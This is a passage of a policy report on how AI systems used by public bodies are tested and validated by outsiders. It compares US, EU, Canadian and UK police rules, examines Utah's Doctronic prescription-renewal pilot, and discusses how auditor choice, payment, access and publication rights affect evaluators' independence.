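The 2026 amendments opened this route to AI in more regulated products, such as medical devices. They also added Article 60a, which lets member states allow real-world tests of AI in cars, aircraft and machinery if they first adopt a framework for the tests. Those frameworks must include most of the Article 60 conditions, but not the one about reversing outputs. The omission makes some sense because a collision can't be undone, but it means the plan has to prevent harm in advance.

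### Regulatory sandboxes

A provider can also test its system in a regulatory sandbox, where a regulator supervises the work for a limited time before launch. The provider and the regulator agree on a plan, which may include testing on real work. Data protection authorities take part if the system processes personal data. Since the amendments, the EU's AI Office can run its own sandbox for some systems, including those built on a general-purpose model from the same company.

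The regulator can watch a pilot more closely in a sandbox than under Article 60, because it can follow the work and raise problems as they come up. Its staff may see that the benefits company has tested its system only on claims with complete files, and ask for some incomplete ones. But the Act doesn't oblige the regulator to run its own tests. A regulator that has spent months helping a company prepare a product may also find it harder to judge that product severely.

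### Canada's peer review

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers federal systems that make administrative decisions or help officials make them. The department answers a questionnaire that places its system at one of four impact levels. The effects on people range from minor, brief and easy to reverse at level I to very serious and irreversible at level IV.

Level I systems need no peer review. At levels II and III, the department must consult at least one qualified expert, and at level IV at least two. Academics, government experts, researchers from non-governmental organisations and specialist contractors can qualify. The department can instead publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. It must publish the review, or a plain-language summary, before the system goes into production.

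Canada's approach resembles the safety engineers' scheme, in which a higher integrity level requires a more independent assessor, but at higher levels Canada mainly requires more experts. A department fills in the questionnaire that determines whether it needs an expert, and it can hire that expert itself. If its staff consider a late payment a minor inconvenience, they could give the fraud tool a lower level than a claimant would.

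The directive doesn't cover systems in test environments, so silent running probably needs no review. But once officials use a tool's outputs to decide real claims in a live pilot, even a small one, it is hard to argue that the tool is still in a test environment. On that reading, the experts review the tool before it affects any claimant, which is earlier than in the United States. Their review may still consist only of reading documents, because the directive doesn't require them to run the system.

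### Guidance for police in England and Wales

In its guidance on AI, the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, advises forces to test a tool on their own data, which is new-data validation. A supplier's results from a city force may not hold for a rural force that records burglaries differently.

The college also advises forces to keep the outputs of beta tests, which are early trials of unfinished software, from affecting the public. For example, a force could let a tool rank reports of domestic abuse by urgency while officers rank them as usual, without seeing the tool's list. The force can then compare both lists with what happened later, and a bad ranking by the tool won't delay a response to anyone. As with any silent running, this can't show whether officers would make better decisions with the tool.

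Forces should consider an independent evaluation for higher-risk tools, but they can decide against one, perhaps because the budget is small or the supplier's figures look good. The advice on beta tests is therefore probably more valuable, since it protects people from a faulty tool even if no outsider examines it.

### How the four compare

| | What triggers outside scrutiny | Who may do it | Before or after people are affected |
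|---|---|---|---|
| **US: M-25-21** | Deployment of high-impact AI; pilots are exempt | Someone in the same agency who took no part in development | Before full deployment, but possibly after a pilot has affected people |
| **EU: AI Act** | Some biometric systems and regulated products; a real-world test of a high-risk system needs an approved plan | A notified body for the assessment; the national regulator for the test plan | The plan comes before the test; the assessment can come after it |
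| **Canada: Directive on Automated Decision-Making** | Impact level II or higher | One or two qualified experts, including academics and contractors | Before production |
| **England and Wales: College of Policing** | A higher-risk tool, if the force decides it needs an evaluation | An independent evaluator | Before, if the force evaluates the tool while its outputs are kept from affecting the public |

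The American requirement is the weakest, because the reviewer isn't really an outsider. At level III, a single contractor's review of the documents can satisfy the Canadian requirement, so it is less strict than it looks.

### Should pilots be exempt?

The case for exempting pilots is that some of the information the rules require can come only from a pilot. Under M-25-21, an impact assessment must support the expected benefits with metrics or qualitative analysis and compare them with the existing process. The department can't measure how much time the fraud tool saves investigators until they use it. If OMB demanded a finished assessment first, the department would probably fill it with the supplier's estimates. Managers might also skip the pilot if a trial in three offices took as much paperwork as a national launch.

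However, the American exemption makes a difference only to pilots of high-impact AI. A tool that summarises internal meetings never had to follow the minimum practices, but the exemption frees the fraud tool from them when the department knows least about its faults. The EU's lawmakers seem to have had this problem in mind. The European Commission's *Recital 141*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, justifies guarantees for real-world testing by citing the testing's possible consequences for individuals.

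The exemption is also broader than the argument for it supports. The department needs a pilot to measure time savings, but it doesn't need one to test the tool on old claims, train the investigators or set up an appeal for people whose payments stop. M-25-21 exempts pilots from those practices too, unless the agency finds them practicable. A conscientious agency will do them anyway, but one in a hurry can decide they would take too long without justifying that decision to anyone outside.

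The European approach is better on this point. A provider can postpone the full assessment until after the test, but it can't test for more than a year, and it needs an approved plan, consent in most cases and a way to reverse the results. OMB could get much of the same protection by limiting the number of people and months each certificate covers and requiring an appeal route from the first day. It could also have the independent reviewer read the pilot's plan before the start, which might take a day or two, a small delay for an eight-week trial. But the fraud pilot could still begin based on the supplier's own accuracy figures, because neither the American nor the European rules would require anyone to reproduce them first.

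## What does joint review with a public-sector operator add?

The benefits department can check a supplier's figures without waiting for a rule. If the contract allows it, the department can run the fraud tool on its own past claims before any payment stops. This is the simplest form of joint review, and it draws on several things an operator has that a developer usually lacks.

### What the operator brings

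The department has the cases the tool will be used on. The supplier may have built the tool on claims from two enthusiastic offices, while the department has claims from every office, including forms that a neighbour filled in and claims from three relatives who share a bank account.

The operator's staff also know what the records mean. A caseworker might explain that one office marks a claim "withdrawn" when the claimant gives up halfway through the form. A supplier that took this to mean "not eligible" would train the tool to refuse people who had found the form too hard.

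The department also learns what happened afterwards, for instance when a tribunal overturns a refusal. But its fraud records have a large gap, because investigators only find fraud in the claims they look into. To learn how much fraud the tool misses, the department has to investigate a random sample of claims the tool didn't flag, which a supplier can't do.

The operator is legally responsible too. In 2020 the Court of Appeal in London ruled against South Wales Police over its use of live facial recognition, partly because the force had never satisfied itself, directly or through independent checks, that the software was free of racial or sex bias. The manufacturer had kept its training data secret for commercial reasons, but the judges held that this did not release the force from its own duty under equality law.

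Finally, the operator can switch the system off, whereas a developer's test team can only recommend doing so. The operator loses that option if its contract makes stopping too expensive.

### How a hidden test set works

The operator's strongest check is a hidden test set, because the developer does not choose the cases. For the benefits tool, the department could draw 1,000 closed claims from all its offices and remove any that the supplier had already seen. Two experienced caseworkers would then decide each claim without seeing the original decision or each other's, and a third would settle their disagreements.

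The fresh decisions matter because the old ones contain mistakes. If tools were scored against the old decisions, one that had learned the offices' recurring mistakes could score higher than one that made no errors.

The department would then run a locked version of the tool on the 1,000 claims. It could tell the supplier how the tool scored on each type of claim, but it would not share the claims themselves. It should also draw a fresh set after one or two attempts, so that the supplier can't submit many versions and pick the one that scored best by chance.

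Keeping the claims hidden is harder when the tool runs on the supplier's servers, because the department has to send the claims there to get the drafts. The department can ask for a copy that runs on government machines. If that isn't possible, it can forbid the supplier to keep the claims, and then choose new ones for any later test.

The best time for such a test is before the department signs anything, when it can compare several suppliers on the same claims and still reject them all. US guidance also supports early testing. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a review by the spending watchdog of Congress, describes an April 2025 OMB memorandum on buying AI, a companion to the one on using it. OMB encourages agencies to test proposed systems before awarding a contract and throughout the purchase. It uses stronger wording for contract terms on government data and intellectual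 property, which it says agencies should have.

### Why agencies struggle to test what they buy

GAO interviewed officials at five agencies and examined 13 AI purchases in depth at four of them. The sample is too small to represent the whole government, but officials at all five agencies said early testing and continuous evaluation were difficult, and all five agencies were short of data scientists and engineers. At the Department of Veterans Affairs, the team buying a system to speed up benefits decisions struggled to write good criteria for choosing between suppliers because it lacked technical expertise. A team without that expertise would also have trouble deciding how to score a hidden test set.

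Contracts can also limit testing and the sharing of outputs. The disaster agency FEMA used an existing contract for software to help communities plan for hazards, because a new one would have taken too long. Officials then found they couldn't require the vendor to do further testing after the award. Another FEMA team couldn't share its damage-assessment model's outputs with state and federal partners because it hadn't obtained the rights. A benefits department that made the same mistake might be unable to give the tool's drafts to a university for scoring.

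Agencies sometimes acquire AI without planning to. The General Services Administration, which buys for the rest of the government, acquired maintenance-tracking software that came with a chatbot it had not asked for. An agency that gets a chatbot this way has no requirements to test it against.

Agencies could save each other some of this work by sharing test methods and contract clauses. However, GAO found that the four agencies it studied most closely were not systematically recording what they had learned, though all four agreed to start.

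### The Utah prescription pilot

Utah has published an unusually full record of a joint review. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can waive state rules for a limited time so a company can try out an AI system. In October 2025, the office, the state's licensing division and the company Doctronic signed a 12-month agreement that lets Doctronic's AI renew prescriptions. KSL's *AI technology set to transform drug prescription renewals in Utah*, a local news report, dates the start of the service to December, and the state announced it on 6 January 2026.

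A patient proves their identity and photographs a pill bottle or an old label. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a database of dispensed medicines, and asks about side effects, other drugs and changes in health. It then approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days, or passes the case to a physician. It can't start a new medicine or change a dose, and the roughly 190 drugs it can renew include no controlled substances.

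Doctronic built the system and runs the service, so it is both developer and operator, as Penda Health was in Nairobi. The state agreed to the plan, receives reports and, like an operator, can end the pilot at any time for any reason. But it treats no patients, so it has no cases or patient records of its own, and the agreement doesn't provide for a hidden test set.

The accuracy figures in Doctronic's application came from a study that the company's two founders co-wrote. In 500 urgent-care visits, the AI's first diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. Urgent care is a strange basis for this pilot, because a new infection raises different questions from a blood pressure pill that someone has taken for years.

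The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which is the signed text despite its title, sets out three phases.

| Phase | Patients | What licensed physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| **2** | The next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
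| **3** | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Some accounts give the first threshold as 250 renewals in each class of drug, but the signed agreement counts patients. The discrepancy probably arose because the state changed its plans. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now moves to phase two separately, once the service has filled 250 prescriptions in that group and the office approves. This is an improvement, because under the old rule 250 patients renewing antacids and allergy pills could have been enough to move blood thinners to phase two.

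The other disagreement is about phase two, which Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes as a check on 10% of cases. Under the signed agreement, physicians check every case in phase two, and sampling starts only in phase three.

### The first five months

In May the state published results from the first five months, all from phase one. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case and usually thought the request unnecessary. In 97% of the recommended renewals, at least one physician found renewal appropriate.

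The AI passed the other 28% of cases to physicians. They agreed with 69% of the escalations made for clinical reasons and called the rest overly cautious.

Doctronic's own physicians produced all these figures. They may well have been careful, but they work for a company that wants to reach phase three, and they were reviewing recommendations they could already see.

The 97% is also less impressive than it looks. A second physician read only the cases that the first had queried, so the second opinion could raise the figure but never lower it. Suppose two physicians each query 9% of renewals, independently of each other. At least one of them would approve

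1 − 0.09² ≈ 99%

of the renewals, but both would approve only 0.91² ≈ 83%. To find out where Doctronic falls between those two numbers, a second physician would have to read some of the renewals that the first had approved.

The agreement rate should also be compared with a baseline. Of every 100 requests, the AI recommended 72, and the first physician approved about 66 of those. If the 31% "overly cautious" rate holds for all 28 escalated cases, physicians would have renewed about 9 of them as well, for a total of roughly 74 or 75. A program that approved every request without asking any questions would therefore have agreed with physicians about three-quarters of the time. On the same assumption, Doctronic's system agreed about 85% of the time, a smaller improvement than a reader of the headline figures might expect.

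The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure but sets no pass marks, so nobody can say whether 91% was a pass. The state did set pass marks in a later pilot with another company, Legion Health. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, Legion needs more than 98% agreement with physicians on its first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000. If the two pilots count agreement in the same way, Doctronic's first results would have fallen short of Legion's pass marks, even with the second physician's help.

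Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That would help patients whose requests it now escalates unnecessarily. But the tuned system would approve cases that the current one wouldn't, so the 91% figure would no longer apply, and the count towards phase two ought to start again.

### Agreement and safety

The American College of Physicians, which represents 163,000 internal medicine physicians and students, wrote to Utah's medical board with concerns about the pilot and asked the board to press for strong safeguards. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, isn't opposed to AI prescribing in principle, but thinks it should meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors. *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (Bressman, 2026) calls the state's approach "a flawed regulatory playbook"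 in its subtitle.

High agreement between the AI and the reviewing physicians does not establish that renewals are safe, because the physicians judged each case on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention their kidney failure, the AI and the physician could both approve a dangerous renewal.

The state has acknowledged much of this. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, points out that Surescripts shows which medicines a patient has collected, but not their laboratory results or diagnoses. It adds that missing information matters most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot treats. The office still decided, for good reasons, not to require patients' full records for renewal. Many Utahns have no regular doctor, pharmacists can already issue emergency refills without a full record, and people who can't get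 a renewal may stop taking their medicine. Under the office's proposal, Doctronic would only have to recommend that patients share their records or book a free video visit, and ask why if they refused.

But the office also argued that the drug list already left out medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. Later in the same memorandum, it proposed requiring laboratory results for three blood thinners and the diuretic chlorthalidone, all of which are on the list.

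To measure safety, someone would have to find out what happened to patients in the weeks after their renewals. Doctronic must report any harm it becomes aware of, and about three months in, the office had heard of no serious incidents. This is mildly reassuring, but a patient hospitalized with a bleed may not think to tell Doctronic. A few hundred cases also provide little information about rare harms, even with perfect follow-up.

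### The medical board's call for suspension

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They argued that every refill needs a fresh clinical judgement about doses, side effects and interactions. They also complained that they had learned of the pilot only after it launched. Yet the agreement signed six months earlier said that Doctronic's results would go to the board.

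The state refused the next day. The heads of the AI office and the licensing division replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a physician still approved every renewal, so patients were already getting the normal standard of care. They said several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and they invited the board to examine the data and comment on future proposals. They also told the members in a footnote that such letters should come only out of public meetings.

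The state's main point is strong for phase one, because suspending the pilot then would have protected patients from very little. It doesn't answer the complaint about who had checked the plan for the later phases, when renewals would reach pharmacies before any physician saw them. In July, the Associated Press story *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported that a five-member board of AI specialists, none of them a doctor, oversaw the programme.

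The protest changed the pilot. In its May memorandum, the office cited public criticism from members of the medical and pharmacy boards and proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list. It also proposed screening questions for patients on blood thinners, and wanted to delete a clause in Doctronic's terms of service saying the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". Flecainide has since come off the list, along with the headache drug butalbital, and the board now has a working group that meets regularly with the office.

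So people with relevant expertise who had no part in launching the pilot found problems that the developer and the state's own reviewers had let through. The state could have had their advice in October 2025 just by meeting with them.

### The independent review

The state has also started a third-party evaluation, according to State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board. The slides also list third-party validation of the reported data as an improvement to the pilot. The evaluation seems to have no published result. An earlier outside test, in which specialists tried to make the system misbehave, found possible weaknesses, but the office judged that the pilot's safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

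According to the same slides, physicians agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. The published figures can't support this claim, because the second physician saw only disputed cases. The outside reviewer could test it by giving the same random sample of cases to two physicians who can't see the AI's answer. If confirmed, the finding would be useful, particularly since the physicians in Penda's study often disagreed about the same notes.

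The pilot was still in phase one after about seven months, although Doctronic told the Associated Press in July that it expected to move to fully automated refills soon. The pilot's 12-month term ended in October 2026. The state can extend the agreement, but whether it has is unclear. No public evidence shows that the pilot has reached phase two.

Utah has tightened the terms for newer pilots. Stevens (2026), in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, reported in October that the state was adding pilots for acne care and physical therapy after childbirth. Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*, notes that the pilots could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review. In the first stage of the acne pilot, two independent physicians must approve every prescription. The company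 can apply to move to the next stage only after at least 95% agreement over hundreds of cases, with no case in which the AI missed a condition that should have stopped it. Outside evaluators approved by the office will also examine new proposals. These requirements would have been useful in Doctronic's pilot, which has produced the most evidence so far but had the weakest terms.

### The operator's own conflicts

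A public body with no shares in the supplier can still want a pilot to succeed. In its reply to the medical board, Utah said its only motive was to find the best public policy. But the Utah Department of Commerce's January press release, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), called Utah the first state to evaluate AI of this kind and said the effort "aims to demonstrate" that such AI can prevent hospital visits and reduce spending. Officials who set out to demonstrate a benefit will find it harder to report that there wasn't one. Three months after the release, the office acknowledged that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

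Expected savings create a stronger conflict of interest when they are already in the budget. If the benefits department has cut 40 caseworker posts because it expects the tool to do their work, a bad result in week seven leaves it with the old workload and fewer people.

The operator may also depend on the supplier for its information. Doctronic writes the monthly reports on its own pilot. Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot, notes that the two sides agreed to change the scope of data collection, sensibly putting safety first and leaving economic and health outcomes for later. Doctronic can also end the agreement at any time, so a state that demands too much could lose the pilot it has just announced. The office is also busy with about 40 new proposals, for which it has asked the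 medical board's help.

### What the police did with bad results

An operator's actions after a test matter a great deal, as British police have shown. The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, tested the live face recognition software used by the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police and published its results in 2023. With the match threshold at 0.6 or higher, it found no statistically significant difference in wrong matches between ethnic groups or between the sexes. At lower thresholds, wrong matches disproportionately affected Black people, so the forces knew which settings to avoid.

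The second case went less well. The laboratory tested another system for the Home Office, one that compares a picture of a suspect with millions of custody photographs in the Police National Database. In December 2025 the Guardian and Liberty Investigates reported, from internal documents, that police leaders had learned in September 2024 that the system was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council had then raised the threshold for a match to reduce the bias, but it reversed the decision the following month, after the share of searches that produced a possible match dropped from 56% to 14% and forces complained that they were losing leads.

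The public learned of the bias only in December 2025, when the Home Office published later tests by the laboratory. At one low setting, the system wrongly suggested a match in 5.5% of searches for Black people and 4.0% for Asian people, compared with 0.04% for white people. The Home Office replied that trained staff check every suggested match and it had bought a new algorithm.

The forces' complaint had some merit, since some of the lost leads must have pointed to the right person. But the fall from 56% to 14% doesn't show how many. Police had the case files, so they could have taken a few hundred of the lost leads and counted how many had identified the suspect correctly. Without such a count, the council was weighing harm to innocent people against the loss to investigations when only the harm had been measured. An independent laboratory had done its part well, but the operator still decided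 in private how to respond to the findings.

### Terms for a joint review

Four terms would prevent most of these problems, and an operator can put all of them into the contract before a pilot starts.

The first is a plan with pass marks that both sides sign in advance. Utah's agreement had phases and measures but no numbers, so there was no pass mark to compare the 91% with. Like an internal team's plan, a joint plan should name the result that stops the expansion. It should also say which changes to the system reset the count and who may change the plan itself. If the two parties can agree to drop a measure, they should have to publish the change and the reason.

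Second, the operator or another public body should hold the record of every case, including the ones everyone agreed on, rather than just a monthly summary from the supplier. It could then draw its own sample and have its own experts score it. In Utah this would mean handling sensitive medical records, but a few hundred cases with the names removed would be enough. The contract should also let the operator pass the system's outputs to an outside evaluator, the kind of right that FEMA's damage-assessment team found it lacked.

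Someone who didn't promote the pilot should have to approve each expansion. Utah requires signatures from its AI office and its licensing division, but both belong to the Department of Commerce, which announced the partnership. The medical board would be more independent, but giving it a veto has a drawback because physicians earn money from the visits that automated renewals might replace. A reasonable compromise would require the board to give a written opinion before phase two, and the state to publish a reply if it went ahead against the board's advice.

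Finally, each party should be free to publish its disagreement without the other's permission, leaving out only patients' details and unfixed security flaws. The medical board's letter and the state's reply are on the Department of Commerce's website, where any patient can read them before asking an AI for a refill. In contrast, people whose photographs police searched for in the custody database had no such chance for more than a year.

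## Who can validate a system from outside, and what compromises them?

Both parties to a joint review usually want the pilot to succeed. If the benefits department plans to stop payments on the fraud tool's advice, it also needs external validation. Several kinds of organisation could provide this, but the supplier can influence any of them by choosing it, paying it, limiting what it sees or controlling what it publishes.

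### The candidates

University researchers are good at answering questions that need a carefully designed study, such as whether a tool changes what happens to patients. They ran the Michigan test of Epic's sepsis model and the trial of AI-drafted police reports. Their main drawback is that they are slow. A research team can spend months getting funding and ethics approval, while the department's pilot lasts eight weeks.

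Commercial testing firms can start sooner. *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, by Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for licensed verifiers, describes several kinds. Some attack a system to find where it breaks, and some employ doctors or hiring managers to judge whether it would work in their field. Others sell platforms on which clients run their own tests, but a supplier that buys one is still testing its own system. Firms that depend on developers' fees also have the most to lose by upsetting them.

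Non-profit evaluators such as METR, which assesses the most capable models, have expertise that is hard to find elsewhere. They still depend on donors and on developers' cooperation, and their views can also bias them. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported attacks on some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters have funded much of the work on AI risk. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* raises the related concern that evaluators and developers' staff often share social circles and ideas about which risks matter. An evaluator concerned mainly with rogue AI may not check how the fraud tool treats a claimant with two part-time jobs.

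Government laboratories have public budgets and can handle secret material, as the National Physical Laboratory did when it tested police face recognition. But not every government can do this alone. Adan and colleagues examined three joint exercises by national AI safety institutes, in which the institutes that led the work also ran the models. Adan and colleagues distinguish contributing content to a test from setting its framework, which includes what counts as harm and how to score the answers. A university that contributes 200 claims to a test with the supplier's scoring rules has contributed only content.

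The newest candidate is the independent verification organisation, a private body that a government licenses or approves to assess AI systems. California created this category in September 2026. Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria, and no developer has to hire a verifier. Connecticut's pilot scheme can approve up to five verifiers. Illinois will require large frontier developers to have a yearly outside audit from 2028. A university, a non-profit or a company could qualify in California, so the licence also serves as a check on the other candidates.

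### Choosing and paying the tester

A supplier that chooses its own tester can look for a lenient one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid agencies to rate their mortgage securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could try another. The agencies knew that their clients could leave, which gave them a reason to be lenient even without a bribe.

The department could choose the tester itself, but it may also want a good result. *Key Institutional Considerations* proposes giving the choice to a separate fund administrator. Evaluators would submit a test plan and a price, and the administrator would pick an evaluator by competition or rotation. The supplier could object to a documented conflict of interest or a lack of expertise but couldn't name a replacement. But there are few qualified evaluators, and those with no links to the supplier may know least about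 its technology. Finding one also takes time.

Payment is harder to fix. California forbids designated verifiers to accept a fee that depends on the result, but allows the company under assessment to pay them at market rates. A verifier on a fixed fee may still want to please the company to win next year's contract. *Key Institutional Considerations* proposes a law requiring companies to pay into a common fund, which would pay evaluators for completing each stage of the work. Evaluators would earn nothing extra for a pass or for finding more faults, and they couldn't sell the company advice on repairs. The fund would need legislation and permanent staff, and careful suppliers would have to pay into it along with careless ones. Everyone who wrote the proposal belongs to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, so they work in the field that the fund would pay for.

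A voluntary fund is easier to set up than a mandatory one but less secure. Meta's Oversight Board reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to run the board for six years. Meta can't take the money back, but the board needs more from Meta to continue.

The College of Policing suggests that police forces ask suppliers to fund independent evaluations. This helps a force with a small budget, but the money comes from the party with the most to gain. It would be safer for the supplier to pay the force a fixed sum in advance and for the force to choose and hire the evaluator. The supplier would probably add the sum to its price, but the force would still control the evaluation.

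### The Gujarat pollution audits

An experiment in India shows what can happen when the tested party can no longer choose or pay its auditor. Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. The factories hire and pay the auditors, who visit three times a year to measure pollution in the air and wastewater. The rules looked strict because auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports.

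Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to change this system for some factories. They took all 473 eligible factories around Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly placed about half in a new scheme for 2009 and 2010. The scheme had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
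2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, about $900. Factories in the old system paid an average of about 24,000 rupees, which was less than a proper audit cost.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically ten days later.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the colleges' readings.

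Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of factories in the old system. They found 56% of readings were within the legal limits, whereas the auditors had reported nearly 85%. The false readings tended to fall just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. This pattern was especially clear for particles in chimney smoke.

| Smoke readings between 75% and 100% of the legal limit | Auditors' reports | Colleges' repeat readings |
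|---|---|---|
| **Old system** | 73% | 19% |
| **New scheme** | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, the new scheme cut the gap between the auditors' and the colleges' compliance rates from 29 percentage points to about 5. Auditors in the scheme also reported pollution levels 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations higher than auditors in the old system. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems, and the same firm reported more truthfully under the new one, so the scheme didn't simply attract more honest auditors.

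About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues surveyed the factories, leaving out those that were also receiving extra inspections in another experiment. They found that actual pollution was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower among factories in the scheme. The dirtiest factories made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator punished extreme violations most severely. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about one factory in ten.

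The experiment can't show which of the four parts mattered most, because every factory in the scheme got all of them. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts support each other. An auditor paid a higher fee could still invent the figures if nobody repeated the readings. Even with repeat readings, a reputation for leniency would win customers if auditors weren't randomly assigned.

It is also unclear how well the results carry over to AI. Engineers can measure smoke and compare it with a legal limit, but two honest evaluators might disagree about whether the benefits tool gives adequate reasons for a refusal. A bonus for matching the second evaluator would then reward agreement instead of accuracy. Gujarat also had dozens of certified audit firms, while far fewer organisations can test a frontier model. Finally, the factories had reason to fear a bad report, but better audits would give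 the tool's supplier no reason to improve it if the department ignored bad reports.

This is still unusually strong evidence, because the researchers randomised the factories and measured the pollution independently. The repeat readings would be the easiest part to copy. If a university tests the fraud tool on 1,000 claims, a second group could score 200 of them again without the university knowing which ones.

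### Limiting what the tester sees

A tester with a secure budget can learn little if the supplier allows it only two weeks and a few hundred queries. The system's operator may not be able to help. According to *Key Institutional Considerations*, Michigan's unemployment insurance agency relied on a contractor, FAST Enterprises, to retrieve data from the agency's algorithmic system. When the state's auditor general asked for data, the agency did not provide complete, credible data on time, which hampered later audits.

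The tester should therefore list what it needs before the test, and someone independent should settle disputes over the list. *Key Institutional Considerations* adds that "insufficient evidence" should be a valid result, so that a supplier can't get a pass by withholding information. Wider access brings burdens such as security checks on the tester's staff and a controlled place to work with confidential claims. The form of payment also matters. Adan and colleagues treat a grant as under the evaluator's control but computing credits as only partly so, since the provider may be able to withdraw them.

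Close access can also make a tester more dependent. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving a METR team employee-like access. The same week, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) described safeguards under discussion between developers and evaluators. One would have a developer's employees watch the evaluators work, and another would bar evaluators embedded at one developer from simultaneously working at another. Both would protect trade secrets. But employees may speak less freely to an evaluator when a colleague is watching, and an evaluator who can work for only one developer has more to lose by falling out with it.

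*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) supported safe harbours, which protect evaluators from legal action over good-faith testing. Safe harbours help outsiders without a contract to test a public product, but don't give them access to a closed pilot in a benefits office.

### Controlling what the tester publishes

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI made a similar promise. The following month, Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. That fear is reasonable, but readers may need the details a company wants to keep secret to judge the risk.

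One partial remedy is to let readers see how a review changed, as METR (2026) did. After METR reviewed a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, Anthropic planned changes to the report. METR published both its original review and an updated one, with a list of the differences, and recommended reading the original. Even the updated version, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk. Readers still cannot see all the confidential material behind the reviews.

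California requires verifiers that redact information from their annual reports to the state to describe what kind of information they removed and why, and to keep the original for five years. The same rule would suit test results. However, a supplier that can't veto publication may show the tester less, so the right to publish works best alongside a contract that guarantees access.

### Evolv's weapon scanners

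Evolv, an American company, sells walk-through scanners to schools and stadiums, and advertised that they used AI to tell weapons from harmless items such as phones. In 2021 the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security, part of the University of Southern Mississippi, tested the scanner and produced a public report and a more detailed private one. The BBC reported in 2022 that, according to the private report, the scanner had missed large knives in 42% of 24 walk-throughs. With so few trials, the true rate could be anywhere from about 22% to 63%, though even 22% would be worrying for a school.

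IPVM, a trade publication that covers security equipment, reported that Evolv had edited the public report together with the centre. If so, the university's name made the report look more independent than it was. Evolv argued that publishing details of the weaknesses would help attackers. That is a fair reason not to publish them, but the company could have shown them to schools in confidence.

In November 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission accused Evolv of making false claims about how well its scanners detected weapons and ignored harmless items. Its complaint described an October 2022 stabbing by a student who had brought a seven-inch knife into a school undetected. The school then raised the scanner's sensitivity and got false alarms about half the time. Evolv settled without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement barred it from making unsupported claims about detecting weapons and required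 it to let some schools cancel their contracts. The case was about Evolv's marketing, so it didn't establish who had changed what in the test report.

A buyer can protect itself by asking the tester, not the vendor, for the full report and any draft the vendor commented on. If the contract between the vendor and the tester forbids sharing these, that is some evidence that the test was not fully independent.

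### The dispute over licensed verifiers

Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a plan in which the government sets safety outcomes and licensed private organisations compete to check whether AI systems meet them. Companies opt in to gain trust and more legal certainty. Supporters argue that specialists understand the technology better than officials do and can update their tests faster than legislators can amend a law.

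In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026), a law professor and fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, accepts that governments are poorly placed to certify frontier models. But Weil objects to outsourcing certification to licensed verifiers because developers would usually choose and pay them, so competition would reward leniency, as it did among the credit-rating agencies. Supporters of outsourcing reply that the state could revoke a lenient verifier's licence. Weil answers that officials would need enough expertise to second-guess the verifier's technical judgements, and if they had it, there would be less reason to outsource the work.

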